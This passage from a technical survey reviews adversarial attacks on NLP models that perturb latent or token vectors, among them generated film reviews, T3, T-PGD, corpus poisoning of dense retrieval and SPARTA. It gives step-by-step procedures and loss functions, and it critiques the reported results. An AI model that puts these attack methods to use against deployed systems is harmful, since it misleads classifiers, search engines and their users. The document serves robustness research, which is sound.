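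## Trained attack generators and perturbed token representations, 2019–2025

The 2017 attack runs a new search for every sentence and retains only what fits into one short vector. *CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) prints two of the attack's results on SNLI, including one in which "two friends waiting for a family together" became "the two workers are married".

Later researchers changed this method in two ways. Some trained a generator once, using the target model's errors in the training objective, so that it could write attack sentences with little or no search. Others continued to search separately for each sentence, but mostly perturbed many vectors instead of one.

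### Film reviews written from scratch

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, trained a VAE to generate film reviews that a sentiment classifier mislabels. The decoder takes a latent code z and a vector for the class, positive or negative. To produce an attack, they draw z from the Gaussian prior, choose a class and decode. The chosen class serves as the correct label, so the attack needs no original sentence and has no limit on latent distance.

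They first trained an ordinary VAE with KL annealing and word dropout, then continued with a larger objective:

loss = VAE loss + φ × adversarial loss + discriminator terms

The adversarial loss, weighted by φ, falls as the target model gives more probability to the wrong class. Each class has its own discriminator, which acts as a GAN's critic. Ren and colleagues explain that without the discriminators, the easiest way to get a "positive" review labelled negative is to put words like "bad" in it.

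Both new terms need gradients that pass through the decoder's choice of words. The Gumbel-Softmax method allows this by adding random noise to the decoder's word scores and converting them into weights that sum to 1. During training, the target model receives a weighted average of word vectors instead of a single word. Training therefore requires full access to the target model, but attacks can be written afterwards without any access.

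The table shows the results for reviews written from scratch, on two collections of film reviews. For the last column, Ren and colleagues checked 100 texts per setting by hand.

| Data | Discriminators | Target model gave the wrong class | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | yes | 90.2% | 75% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | no | 94.1% | 15% |
| IMDB | yes | 93.9% | 73% |
| IMDB | no | 94.3% | 12% |

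The version without discriminators had the higher success rate, but the classifier can have truly misclassified at most 15% of that version's texts. Most of its successes were therefore reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. Even with discriminators, about a quarter of the texts were not valid.

The discriminators also made the text more fluent, lowering its "perplexity" on Rotten Tomatoes from 7.32 to 2.79. The paper's formula omits the usual exponential, so if the logarithms are natural, these values would correspond to ordinary perplexities of about 1,500 and 16.

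The same model can also rewrite an existing review by encoding it and then decoding it with its true class. This changed the classifier's output for 87.1% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 92.8% of IMDB reviews. TextBugger, an attack that misspells words or swaps in synonyms, changed it for 85.1% and 90.5%. Each rewrite took 0.014 seconds, compared with 0.05 for TextBugger, but training took about an hour for Rotten Tomatoes, so the generator would save time overall only after about 100,000 rewrites.

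The human check covered only the reviews written from scratch, and the paper gives no similarity scores for the rewrites. In one printed example, the attack changed "read the novel" to "love the book" and "liked" to "loved" in a negative review. The classifier then labeled the review positive with 94% confidence. That label is wrong, since the review still ends with "i think it sucks", but the attack caused the error partly by adding praise.

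### Questions written from database queries

In *Generating Semantically Valid Adversarial Questions for TableQA*, Zhu, Zhou and Xia (2020) constrained the meaning of generated text much more tightly than a class label does. They attacked SQLova, a system that answers questions about a table by translating them into SQL, a database query language. Their generator, SAGE, takes the correct SQL query as input and generates a question for it. The question is valid if its correct translation is still that query.

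SAGE is a variant of the Wasserstein autoencoder. It encodes each input as a Gaussian distribution, as a VAE does, but penalises only the mismatch between the overall distribution of encodings and the prior, which it estimates by comparing samples, without a critic. The decoder can also attend to the SQL query and copy from it, so the latent vector z doesn't have to encode the query's full meaning. Placeholders replace names and numbers so that the decoder doesn't garble them.

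Training uses two more terms, which compete. One rewards similarity to the original question, measured by SIMILE, a cosine similarity between sentence vectors from a model trained on paraphrases. The other rewards errors by SQLova, using Gumbel-Softmax to obtain gradients. The similarity term discourages large changes of meaning but sets no fixed limit on them.

The table compares SAGE with a version trained without SQLova's errors and with two attacks that replace a single token. The original questions had a perplexity of 816.

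| Attack | SQLova's query became wrong | Judged valid by people | SIMILE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a token with any other | 49.5% | 20.3% | 87.4 | 1,596 |
| Replace a token with one of its 10 nearest neighbours | 23.8% | 64.0% | 93.3 | 1,106 |
| Generator trained without SQLova's errors | 7.8% | 90.3% | 84.3 | 610 |
| SAGE | 17.6% | 78.7% | 82.4 | 710 |

Training on SQLova's errors raised the success rate by 10 percentage points and lowered validity by 12. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the two objectives are "not perfectly aligned".

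They also conclude that SAGE produces the most real adversarial questions, which the table doesn't clearly support. If validity and success were independent, about 14% of SAGE's questions would be both valid and successful, compared with 15% for the nearest-neighbour attack. The true shares are probably lower, because a question whose meaning has changed is more likely to change the query. SAGE's advantage in fluency is clearer. Annotators ranked its questions 2.71 on average, where 1 is best, and the nearest-neighbour attack's questions 3.39.

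The crudest token-replacement method scored higher on SIMILE than every version of the generator, although people found only a fifth of that method's questions valid. SIMILE ignores word order, and replacing one token leaves all the others in place, so the score can stay high even when the replaced token was essential to the question.

In one successful attack, SAGE changed "What is the sum of wins after 1999?" to "How many wins have a year later than 1999 ?", and SQLova switched from adding up the wins to counting table entries. The annotators accepted the new question as valid, but "how many" can be read as asking for a count, so the rewrite may have changed the question's meaning.

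### Reviews moved to another product

CAT-Gen attacks a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews by changing a review's product category, one of 10, which should not affect the correct sentiment label. An encoder and decoder first learn to copy reviews, with the category as an extra input. The decoder then learns to write for a different category, guided by a separate category classifier.

For each review, the attack tries all nine other categories and keeps the output on which the target model does worst. Because there are so few options to search, the attacker needs the target model's probabilities but not its gradients. Only the decoder's training to copy its input limits how much the output can differ from the original review.

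The new reviews had a BLEU score of 38.8 against the originals, compared with 64.3 for the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues and 68.9 for TextFooler. Wang and colleagues treat the lower score as an advantage because it indicates more varied wording. CAT-Gen's reviews also had the lowest perplexity under two of three language models, and TextFooler's had the lowest under the third.

The paper assumes that the sentiment stays the same and reports no human ratings. In one example, the owner of an "amazing knife" had "only switched because i got tired of the same old knife". The altered review has an "amazing case" with the "only problem because i got tired of the same old kindle". The added word "problem" makes the review more negative.

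Changes in the reviews' actual sentiment could also explain the result that Wang and colleagues emphasise most. They retrained the target model from scratch and tested it on attacks that had fooled the first version. The new model classified 49.3% of CAT-Gen's examples correctly, compared with 82.9% and 84.7% for the two word-swapping attacks. They conclude that CAT-Gen finds weaknesses that are more likely to survive retraining. But if an attack changes a review's sentiment, any competent classifier will disagree with the original label, even after retraining.

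### What training once gains and gives up

A trained generator shifts the computation for an attack from each sentence to the training run. The 2017 search could take thousands of queries for one sentence, while Ren and colleagues' generator needs none after training. Later work with reinforcement learning over sentence codes also trains in advance.

The drawback of a trained generator is that the attacker no longer learns how close a sentence is to one that changes the output. A separate search for each sentence at least returns the shortest successful step it found, while a generator produces whatever worked well on average during training, which may be the same few changes repeated.

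This may also make its attacks easier to defend against. After Ren and colleagues added generated reviews to the target model's training data, the model's accuracy on new attacks rose from 0 to over 90%. With CAT-Gen, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 49.3% to 92.5%, while training on TextFooler's examples raised it only to 52.7%.

Retraining may have fixed a real weakness in the models, or it may have taught them to recognise the generator's style and reverse their answer. Reversing gives the correct answer when there are two classes and the test contains only attacks that fooled the earlier model. Testing the retrained models on the generator's unsuccessful outputs would distinguish between the two explanations.

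### Searches over several vectors

The second departure still runs a search for each sentence but usually perturbs several vectors instead of one. *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) perturbs vectors arranged in a tree. T-PGD, from *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), perturbs one vector per token. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) does the same with documents in a search engine. For contrast, the table includes the single-vector attack from *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas, 2024).

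| Attack | What it perturbs | Limit on the step | How it recovers text | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3, sentence level | the vector at the root of the tree | penalty on length | tree decoder | target model's gradients |
| T3, word level | one vector per word | penalty on length | tree decoder | target model's gradients |
| T-PGD | one vector per token | maximum total length | BERT's output layer | target model's labels, and gradients of a substitute |
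| Sooksatra and colleagues | one vector of 512 numbers | 0.05 per number | LSTM decoder | target model's gradients |
| Li and colleagues | one vector per token | penalty on squared distance | trained Transformer | the search engine's encoder |

### A tree of vectors

T3 uses a dependency tree, which links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. The encoder combines word vectors from the leaves of the tree up to the root. The decoder receives the same tree and works down from the root, choosing each word based partly on the one above it. The tree therefore fixes the number of words and their grammatical relations before decoding begins.

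The search minimises

‖δ‖ + c × g(z + δ)

where δ is the perturbation, c is a weight, and g falls as the target model moves towards an answer that the attacker has chosen. It follows gradients for up to 100 steps, with a weighted blend of words in place of the decoder's hard choices.

T3 then adds the decoded sentence to the original text without replacing anything, so the evidence for the correct answer remains. In one example, the review calls a place awful, and T3 adds the sentence "I kept expecting to see chickens and chickens walking around". BERT's rating wrongly changed from the most negative to the most positive.

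For question answering, T3 turns the question into a statement with a false answer, then perturbs the statement. For the question "Who ended the series in 1989?", it added the sentence "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", and BERT answered "Donald Trump". The added sentence is about another programme and another year, so it doesn't change the correct answer. To avoid contradictions, the search rejects any sentence that shares a word with the sentence containing the true answer.

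The word-level attack by Wang, Pei and colleagues made BERT give the chosen rating for 99.0% of reviews. The rate was 49.9% when the sentences had been made for a different classifier. On questions, the word-level attack forced the chosen answer more often than the sentence-level one (43.4% against 32.1% for BERT), but people preferred the sentence-level text in 69.5% of comparisons. The paper reports no perplexity or similarity scores.

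The added sentences also affected people, though far less. Human accuracy on reviews fell from 95% to 82%, and the human score on questions fell from 91.0 to between 81.8 and 82.9. Wang, Pei and colleagues attribute part of the drop on questions to random tie-breaking between annotators. Resolving ties in favour of the correct answer raised the 82.9 score to 89.2, but the same rule could also raise the score on unaltered passages.

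They also attacked an older question-answering model with an ordinary LSTM autoencoder in place of the tree autoencoder. Without an attack, the model answered 60.0% of questions exactly right. This fell to 51.3% with the LSTM version, 29.3% with the sentence-level tree version and 15.0% with the word-level tree version. The LSTM version also reconstructed sentences less well than the tree autoencoder, unsurprisingly, since it had to work out the sentence structure that the tree decoder is given.

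### One vector per token

T-PGD needs no new decoder. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and its output layer converts the final vector at each position into a token. *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers* (2020) reports that this layer still recovered the input fairly well when applied to vectors from BERT's earlier layers, which it never processed in training.

The attack works as follows:

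1. Hide one random word and look up the vector for every token.
2. Add a small perturbation and run the vectors through part of BERT.
3. Use the output layer to turn the vector at each position back into a token.
4. If the sentence is new and more similar to the original than any earlier candidate, send it to the target model.
5. Stop if the label is wrong, the similarity is above a threshold and no word has become its antonym.
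6. Otherwise, adjust the perturbation along the gradient of a substitute classifier, keep its total length below ε, and return to step 2.

Each round continues from the perturbed vectors rather than the decoded words, so steps too small to change any word can add up until one position decodes to a different token.

The table compares T-PGD with BERT-Attack, which replaces important words with words that BERT predicts and needs the target model's confidence scores. Both attacks target BERT on film-review sentiment (SST-2), entailment (MNLI) and news topics (AG's News). A separate sentence encoder computes the similarity scores.

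| Data | Attack | Success | Similarity | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | T-PGD | 97.0% | 0.92 | 344 |
| SST-2 | BERT-Attack | 90.4% | 0.81 | 379 |
| MNLI | T-PGD | 94.0% | 0.92 | 297 |
| MNLI | BERT-Attack | 87.7% | 0.87 | 484 |
| AG's News | T-PGD | 94.5% | 0.75 | 625 |
| AG's News | BERT-Attack | 81.3% | 0.84 | 431 |

T-PGD did better on every measure for the first two tasks, but its news texts were less similar to the originals and less fluent. Against three other target models, its news texts had similarities of 0.87 to 0.89. The gradient matters a great deal, since random perturbations of comparable size succeeded on only 47.5% of the SST-2 sentences, with a similarity of 0.79. The substitute model can be trained without the target model's training data. One trained on other film reviews still gave a success rate of 93.3%.

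Part of the loss function rewards keeping the original words. When Yuan and colleagues removed that part, attack success on SST-2 reached 100%, but similarity fell to 0.79 and the increase in perplexity rose to 876.

Human judges gave the expected sentiment label to 92% of original SST-2 sentences, 68% of T-PGD's and 48% of BERT-Attack's. Guessing between the two labels would give 50%. T-PGD did clearly better than BERT-Attack, but judges did not see the original sentiment in about a third of its sentences, despite an average similarity of 0.92.

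Attacks on translation models can also follow gradients through token representations. *TransFool* (Dolamic, 2023) combines gradient steps with a language model's word vectors to keep the altered sentence fluent. The attack severely reduced translation quality while keeping the altered sentences very similar to the originals, and it also worked on translation models the attacker had no access to.

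### Why token vectors keep the wording

The standard BERT model represents each token with 768 numbers, so an average SST-2 sentence of 16.5 words takes nearly 13,000 numbers, compared with 300 for a code in the 2017 attack. Token vectors can therefore hold far more detail about the exact wording, and each one mainly has to identify a single token.

Changes also stay more local than with an autoregressive decoder, where one switched word can alter the rest of the sentence. BERT's output layer predicts each token separately, so a switch at one position doesn't force a change at the next, though other words may still change because the vectors influence each other inside BERT. When T-PGD attacked another model, XLNet, on SST-2, it altered 14.8% of the words, or about two and a half per sentence.

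The same design rules out most restructuring. Turning "The dog chased the cat" into "The cat was chased by the dog" adds two words and moves most of the others. With one output per position, the attack cannot add words, and to reorder the rest it would have to change almost every vector at once. A tree decoder has a similar limit because it keeps the original tree.

In practice, T-PGD's results look much like word substitution. In a review saying that a film "looks like a high school film project completed the day before it was due", the attack replaced "high" with "unique". In a review of another film, it changed "bounces all over the map" to "bounce & all over & map". Researchers developing such attacks have largely given up on the original goal of rewording a whole sentence at once.

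A sentence can keep most of its words and still change meaning. Yuan and colleagues added the antonym check because words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. The check wouldn't catch an ordinary word being replaced with "never".

### News stories through a single vector

Sooksatra and colleagues show what can happen when one vector has to represent a longer text. They first presented the work at a 2022 workshop as the first attack of its kind on text classifiers, although T3 had already followed gradients through a latent space in 2019.

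BERT encodes a news story as 512 numbers, and an LSTM decodes them. A small classifier trained alongside them encourages the code to reflect the story's topic. The attack makes one move:

z* = z + 0.05 × sign(gradient of the target model's loss)

Each number in the code moves up or down by 0.05 if its gradient is non-zero, so the step's length is at most 0.05 × √512, or about 1.1.

The original content was already lost before this step. Without any perturbation, a story about American cyclists winning Olympic medals became one about cricket between India and Australia, and a story about Burundi seeking sanctions against rebels became one about Israeli troops in Gaza. Both kept their topic labels (sport and world news), which the extra classifier encouraged.

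Sooksatra and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the target model gives the unperturbed reconstruction the original label. This excludes some reconstruction errors, but it doesn't check whether the decoded text still tells the same story. Success rates ranged from 15% for world news to 33% for science and technology. The target model wrongly labelled one decoded text, about the Houston Astros baseball team, as "world". Another text, originally from science and technology, described a government education department and voting machines after decoding, and "world" is a defensible label for that. The paper reports no perplexity scores, similarity scores or human ratings.

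### Nonsense documents for a search engine

Li and colleagues attack dense retrieval, in which a search engine encodes queries and documents as vectors and ranks documents by how well their vectors match the query's. The attacker wants to add a useless document that ranks as highly as a good one. The attack changes the meaning but keeps the model's output, the opposite of most attacks, and exploits what Tramèr and colleagues call invariance errors.

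The attack starts from a real document and encodes every token as a vector. A small network, trained anew for each document, then perturbs these vectors to minimise

squared distance from the original vectors − min(loss on the original words, 5)

The second term rewards vectors that no longer decode to the original words. The reward stops growing at 5 nats, where the original words have a typical probability of about 0.7%. A separate Transformer, which recovers about 99% of tokens from unperturbed vectors, turns the perturbed vectors into text. The search engine then encodes this text from scratch, so the attack works only if the new vector is still close to the original document's.

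One original document included the sentence "You can make loans to people and collect interest." The attack produced "you. to to to money to taxes. taxes tax."

Li and colleagues compare their attack with HotFlip, which uses gradients to replace one token at a time. The table shows results against the retrieval model SimLM on three of the six datasets.

| Measure | TREC 2019: new attack | TREC 2019: HotFlip | Natural Questions: new attack | Natural Questions: HotFlip | Quora: new attack | Quora: HotFlip |
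|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98% | 90% | 42% | 56% | 4% | 14% |
| Reached the top 10 | 43% | 68% | 49% | 77% | 32% | 53% |
| Perplexity | 189 | 6,033 | 231 | 8,022 | 462 | 59,469 |
| Seconds per document | 120 | 512 | 128 | 588 | 97 | 137 |

Success here means ranking above at least one relevant document. This is easy on TREC 2019, where a query has 95 relevant documents on average, and even random noise in the token vectors succeeded 74% of the time. Reaching the top 10 is harder, and HotFlip did better on that measure on all six datasets. Li and colleagues describe the two attacks as comparable in effectiveness, which fits the top-50 results better than the top-10 ones. Their method's clear advantages are speed and low perplexity.

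The documents are not readable despite their low perplexity. Repeated common words are easy for a language model to predict, which may be why such text can pass a perplexity filter. Three experts examined 30 of the documents, and in 93% of their answers they said the new document did not express the same information as the original, which counts as a success for this attack.

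## Attacks through large pretrained sentence autoencoders, 2023–2026

Attacks that perturb one vector per token keep most of the wording but rarely restructure a sentence. In 2025, Zinkovich and colleagues returned to a single vector for the whole sentence with SPARTA, an attack that searches the codes of SONAR. SONAR is a large pretrained autoencoder that reconstructs ordinary sentences far better than the small models of 2015 to 2020. Its training also uses pairs of sentences with the same meaning, which the training of those earlier models did not.

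### One vector for 200 languages

*SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) started from a pretrained translation model with about a billion parameters, whose encoder and decoder each have 24 Transformer layers. SONAR's encoder averages its token vectors into one, and the decoder generates the whole sentence from that average, whereas the decoder of an ordinary translation model can use a separate vector for every source token. The output can be in the original language, as in an autoencoder, or in any of about 200 others.

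Zinkovich and colleagues give the length of the code as 768 numbers, but it is probably 1,024, which both *SONAR-LLM* (2025) and *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech* (2024) report for the same model.

SONAR often paraphrases a sentence even when its code has not been altered. In one example from Duquenne and colleagues, "cautioned" was decoded as "warned" and "early days" as "early stages".

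### How translation brings in meaning

Shuffling the codes among the sentences doesn't change a plain reconstruction loss, but training on translation links some of the sentences. If "The film was wonderful" and its Spanish translation both have to produce the same French sentence, the decoder's task is easiest when the two have similar codes.

But Duquenne and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this, because a deep decoder can also learn to produce the same sentence from two distant codes. They therefore add a similarity loss, the squared distance between the codes of a sentence and its translation. On its own, this loss would push every sentence to the same code, but the decoder could not then tell the sentences apart, so the translation loss prevents it. A small denoising loss, for which the decoder restores a corrupted sentence in the same language, helps to keep details. The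 total is:

loss = translation loss + 0.1 × similarity loss + 0.01 × denoising loss

The table compares several combinations, with results averaged over 200 languages. An error means that the English code nearest to a foreign sentence's code is not the code of its translation. The harder version of the test adds copies of the English sentences with altered names, numbers or causal relations.

| Training losses | Reconstruction BLEU | Errors | Errors with altered copies |
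|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 28.6 | 1.3% | 19.6% |
| Translation and plain reconstruction | 94.6 | 15.9% | 65.7% |
| Translation and similarity | 27.2 | 1.3% | 14.3% |
| All three (SONAR) | 32.4 | 1.4% | 15.2% |
| SONAR with a retrained decoder | 41.7 | 1.4% | 15.2% |

When training included plain reconstruction, the model copied sentences almost perfectly but arranged them worst in the latent space. A single vector can evidently hold nearly all of a sentence's wording, so limited capacity does not explain the lower BLEU scores in the other rows.

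For the last row, Duquenne and colleagues froze the encoder, which kept the codes unchanged, and retrained only the decoder. They picked random points between the codes of a sentence and its translation, and trained the decoder to generate the translation from those points. This raised the reconstruction score by 9.3 BLEU points.

### What the harder test shows

The test with altered copies comes close to what an attacker needs, because each copy is a small edit that changes the meaning. SONAR does fairly well on it. Its error rate is 4.8% for French. Its average over the 98 languages that two older sentence encoders also cover is 9.3%, compared with 15.4% and 27.5% for those encoders.

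Still, the test probably overstates how useful SONAR is for attacks. It compares translations, which the similarity loss directly pulls together. The loss pulls two English rewordings together only through any translations they share. The test also requires only that the true translation be the nearest sentence, so an altered copy may be just slightly further away, well within reach of a search.

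The translation and similarity losses bring together sentences that mean the same, but they don't determine which different meanings become neighbours. In an idealised model, a sentence and all its translations could swap places in the latent space with another such group without changing either loss. "The film was wonderful" and "The film was woeful" could therefore have adjacent codes in every language. Only the denoising loss would favour some arrangements over others, and it has a weight of 0.01 and tends to reward placing similarly worded sentences close together.

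### SPARTA step by step

SPARTA attacks reasoning segmentation models, which take an image and a query, such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?", and produce a mask marking the pixels of the object the query refers to. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the model's mask and the correct mask divided by the total area the two masks cover. It is 1 for a perfect mask and 0 if the two don't overlap.

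The attack needs the correct mask and the target model's output, but not its gradients. It works as follows:

1. Encode the original query as z₀, and set up a Gaussian distribution over codes with its mean μ at z₀.
2. Draw 32 codes from this distribution and decode each into a query.
3. Run the target model on the image with each new query. The reward for a code is minus the IoU.
4. Subtract a learned baseline from the rewards and rescale them to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The result for each code is its advantage, A.
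5. Adjust the distribution so that codes with positive advantages become more likely.
6. Decode the new μ, save the sentence as a candidate, and return to step 2.

Suppose a batch had only four codes, with IoUs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Ignoring the baseline, their advantages would be about −0.7, −0.7, −0.3 and 1.7, so μ would move towards the fourth code and away from the others.

The adjustment in step 5 minimises

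−2 × average of min(ρA, clip(ρ) × A) + 50,000 × ‖μ − z₀‖²

plus a term that trains the baseline. Here ρ is the probability density that the adjusted distribution gives a code, divided by the density under the distribution that produced it. Clipping limits ρ to between 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive to change the distribution too much on the strength of one batch. This is a standard reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

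The algorithm that Zinkovich and colleagues print uses each batch for only one adjustment, so ρ is exactly 1 when the adjustment begins and the clipping has no effect. Clipping would matter if the attack reused each batch several times, and the 100 "PPO epochs" in their list of settings may refer to such reuse.

### A penalty in place of a limit

The last term of the objective penalizes moving μ and is meant to preserve the meaning. The penalty is 5 for a move of 0.01 and 500 for a move of 0.1, while the advantages are typically around 1 in size. In *Large Concept Models* (2024), Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues trained models to predict the SONAR code of the next sentence in a text, and the predictions were on average between 0.18 and 0.32 away from the true code. If SPARTA uses codes on the same scale, the penalty should tend to limit μ's movement to a small fraction of this distance.

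The penalty applies only to μ. The 32 sampled codes can be further away, depending on the width of the distribution.

As in the 2017 attack, the search has no term for the correct answer. If a decoded query refers to the dessert instead of the spoon, the target model should mark different pixels, and the resulting low IoU gives a high reward. After the search, SPARTA removes duplicates and queries that don't lower the IoU, then uses a language model and two simple filters to reject invalid paraphrases like this one. In a test against human labels, about a third of the paraphrases that passed were invalid. SPARTA keeps the remaining candidate with the largest relative drop in IoU.

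This final check makes reconstruction errors less of a problem than in earlier attacks. If decoding a code that the search hasn't moved gives a valid paraphrase, and the target model gets it wrong, the error is still real. But such an error would not show that the search was useful, and Zinkovich and colleagues don't report how often the plain reconstruction was enough to cause one.

### Results on six models

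Zinkovich and colleagues, who presented the work at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, used 300 queries from each of two datasets, ReasonSeg and LLM-Seg40K. They attacked six trained versions of three models (LISA, LISA++ and GSVA) and compared SPARTA with three other methods:

- **GBDA** follows the target model's gradients to replace tokens. It can't add or remove any.
- **Simple paraphrase** asks the language model Qwen3-32B to paraphrase the query once.
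- **PAIR** also uses Qwen3-32B, but shows it the IoU of its last attempt and asks it to try again. Other researchers had developed PAIR to find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training.

The table shows the percentage of queries for which each method found an accepted paraphrase that lowered the IoU by at least 10% of its original value. "Expl." marks versions of LISA trained to explain their answers.

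| Target model | GBDA, LLM-Seg40K | Simple, LLM-Seg40K | PAIR, LLM-Seg40K | SPARTA, LLM-Seg40K | GBDA, ReasonSeg | Simple, ReasonSeg | PAIR, ReasonSeg | SPARTA, ReasonSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA 7B | 8.4 | 25.1 | 22.5 | 42.4 | 12.6 | 24.9 | 23.4 | 40.8 |
| LISA expl. 7B | 7.5 | 21.0 | 25.5 | 42.5 | 5.8 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 26.9 |
| LISA 13B | 4.5 | 18.8 | 21.0 | 38.4 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
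| LISA expl. 13B | 6.2 | 18.5 | 21.8 | 40.8 | 6.7 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 32.8 |
| LISA++ 7B | 1.7 | 19.7 | 14.0 | 23.9 | 5.4 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 23.1 |
| GSVA 13B | 4.6 | 23.1 | 29.5 | 44.5 | 14.4 | 23.0 | 25.4 | 37.0 |

SPARTA had the highest rate in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Zinkovich and colleagues' main measure is the success rate averaged over all possible thresholds for the drop in IoU. By this measure, SPARTA beat the best other method by an average of 84% on LLM-Seg40K and 29% on ReasonSeg.

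PAIR scored higher on that measure for two models, both on ReasonSeg. For the explanatory 7B version of LISA, the difference was negligible (14.6 against SPARTA's 14.0), and SPARTA did better at the 10% threshold. For LISA++, PAIR's average was clearly higher (21.1 against 15.4).

The methods also succeeded on different queries. Using the best paraphrase from any method for each query raised the success rate against LISA 7B on ReasonSeg from 40.8% with SPARTA alone to 68.7%.

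### Ten iterations or a hundred

Zinkovich and colleagues state that they gave PAIR 10 rounds per query to match SPARTA's number of iterations, but they list SPARTA's settings as 100 iterations with 32 samples each. The table shows what each iteration count would imply, assuming that SPARTA's only candidates are the decoded means and that scoring each one takes one more query.

| Method | Candidates per original query | Queries to the target model |
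|---|---|---|
| Simple paraphrase | 1 | 1 |
| PAIR | 10 | 10 |
| SPARTA, 10 iterations | 10 | 330 |
| SPARTA, 100 iterations | 100 | 3,300 |

Even if the number of iterations matched, SPARTA would have queried the target model 33 times as often as PAIR. With 100 iterations, it would also have had ten times as many candidates to pick the best from.

The computing time makes 100 iterations plausible. The experiments took 1,728 hours of processor time for 3,600 combinations of query and target model, or about 29 minutes each. If SPARTA used most of that time, it could have made 3,300 queries at half a second each.

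More attempts could raise the simple paraphrase's success rate a lot. A single paraphrase succeeded against LISA 7B on LLM-Seg40K 25.1% of the time. If a second had the same, independent chance, two attempts would succeed 44% of the time, slightly more than SPARTA's 42.4%. The real gain would be smaller because some queries are hard to attack with any number of paraphrases. Still, comparing SPARTA with 100 paraphrases would be much fairer than comparing it with one.

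It is less clear that PAIR would benefit. In 4 of the 12 comparisons, its 10 rounds did worse than a single simple paraphrase. One reason may be that trying to lower the IoU led it to write riddles. For example, it replaced "the sauce" with "the component that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish". The filters are designed to reject such phrases.

GBDA had the advantage of using the target model's gradients, and its best settings allow 400 steps. It probably scored low because it can only replace tokens.

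To show how much the learning contributes, SPARTA could also be compared with an attack that draws the same number of codes from a fixed Gaussian around z₀, decodes them and keeps the best valid paraphrase. In T-PGD, the attack on token vectors, replacing the gradient with random perturbations halved the success rate. Without a similar test for SPARTA, it is unclear whether its lead comes from the policy updates, SONAR's good decoder or the thousands of attempts.

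### Length as a direction in the latent space

Zinkovich and colleagues also studied SONAR's codes, using the 790 queries in the ReasonSeg test set. SONAR reconstructed the queries well, with a BLEU score of 0.72 out of 1. Two other text decoders, neither trained on these queries, scored 0.22 and 0.02.

One coordinate of the code had a correlation of −0.956 with the number of tokens in the query, so shorter queries tended to have higher values. For 100 randomly chosen coordinates, the absolute correlation averaged 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

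Zinkovich and colleagues warn that this can make two texts of different lengths seem less similar than they are. But a single coordinate out of about 1,000 would hardly affect the distance unless its values varied much more than the others'. The weaker correlations may matter more. The square of a correlation is the share of a coordinate's variance associated with length, and it averages about 0.06 for the random coordinates. If all coordinates have a similar spread, about 6% of the average squared distance between two queries is associated with length.

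This share is small for unrelated sentences but can be large for close paraphrases. Suppose the average squared distance between unrelated queries is 100. A paraphrase of "the youngest person" that differs from it in length as much as two random queries do would then be at a squared distance of at least 6. If changing "youngest" to "oldest" adds only 4 (an invented figure), the query about the wrong person is closer than the paraphrase. SPARTA's penalty would then favour the wrong query, and would generally discourage rewordings that make a query much longer or shorter.

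### Paraphrase groups

ReasonSeg provides up to five paraphrases of each query, and Zinkovich and colleagues used them to check whether paraphrases have nearby codes. One measure was the share of a query's paraphrases that are among its nearest neighbours. The other was the average distance from a query to the centre of its own paraphrase group, divided by the average distance between the centres of different groups.

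SONAR separated the groups about as well as the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. SONAR's separation gradually got worse as the limit on query length rose from 20 to 35 words.

These results are better than any available for the sentence VAEs and ARAE, but the test is easier than an attack. The other groups are mostly about different objects in different images, so a model can do well by recognising the topic. The altered copies in the translation test are a harder comparison.

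Barrault and colleagues describe SONAR's geometry as local, in that its training brings sentences with very similar meanings close together, without special guarantees for loosely related ones. An attack searches only locally, but it relies on the converse, that sentences with nearby codes have similar meanings. The training losses do much less to ensure this.

### Fragile codes

The systems in *Large Concept Models* generate text by predicting SONAR codes one at a time and decoding each into a sentence. Because these predictions are never exact, Barrault and colleagues examined how much a small error in a code would change the decoded sentence. They found that slightly perturbing some codes could cause a "drastic loss of semantic information", and called these codes fragile.

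To measure fragility, they rescaled the code's coordinates to a similar range and mixed the code with random noise ε:

z′ = √(1 − α) × z + √α × ε

They decoded z′ for 50 million pieces of text at nine noise levels, from α = 0.1 to 0.9. They compared the results with the original text using BLEU and the cosine similarity between sentence vectors from a separate encoder. Even at the lowest level, the noise is about a third as strong as what remains of the code, which is a large perturbation for an attack.

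BLEU fell faster than cosine similarity as the noise increased, which suggests that some changes were paraphrases. Longer sentences were more fragile, and Barrault and colleagues expect serious difficulties above 250 characters. The queries in SPARTA's experiments are mostly shorter, averaging 15.2 words on LLM-Seg40K. The most fragile 5% of texts typically consisted of links, references, identifiers, numbers or a mixture of languages. Short technical phrases could also be more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length.

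Fragility depends on the decoder as well as the code. Barrault and colleagues trained a new English decoder on noisy codes but kept the encoder unchanged, so the codes and the distances between them stayed the same. Even without noise, the new decoder raised reconstruction BLEU from 75.7 to 87.5 on web pages and from 70.5 to 85.6 on books. As they added noise, similarity to the original sentence also fell much more slowly than with the old decoder.

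*Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), which extends the model to many more languages, likewise ends with a stage that trains the decoder on a frozen encoder.

### Decoders that tolerate errors

Other researchers have trained the encoder and decoder together so that the decoder tolerates small errors. They mostly work on text generation and do not study attacks, but they encounter the same jumps between unrelated outputs.

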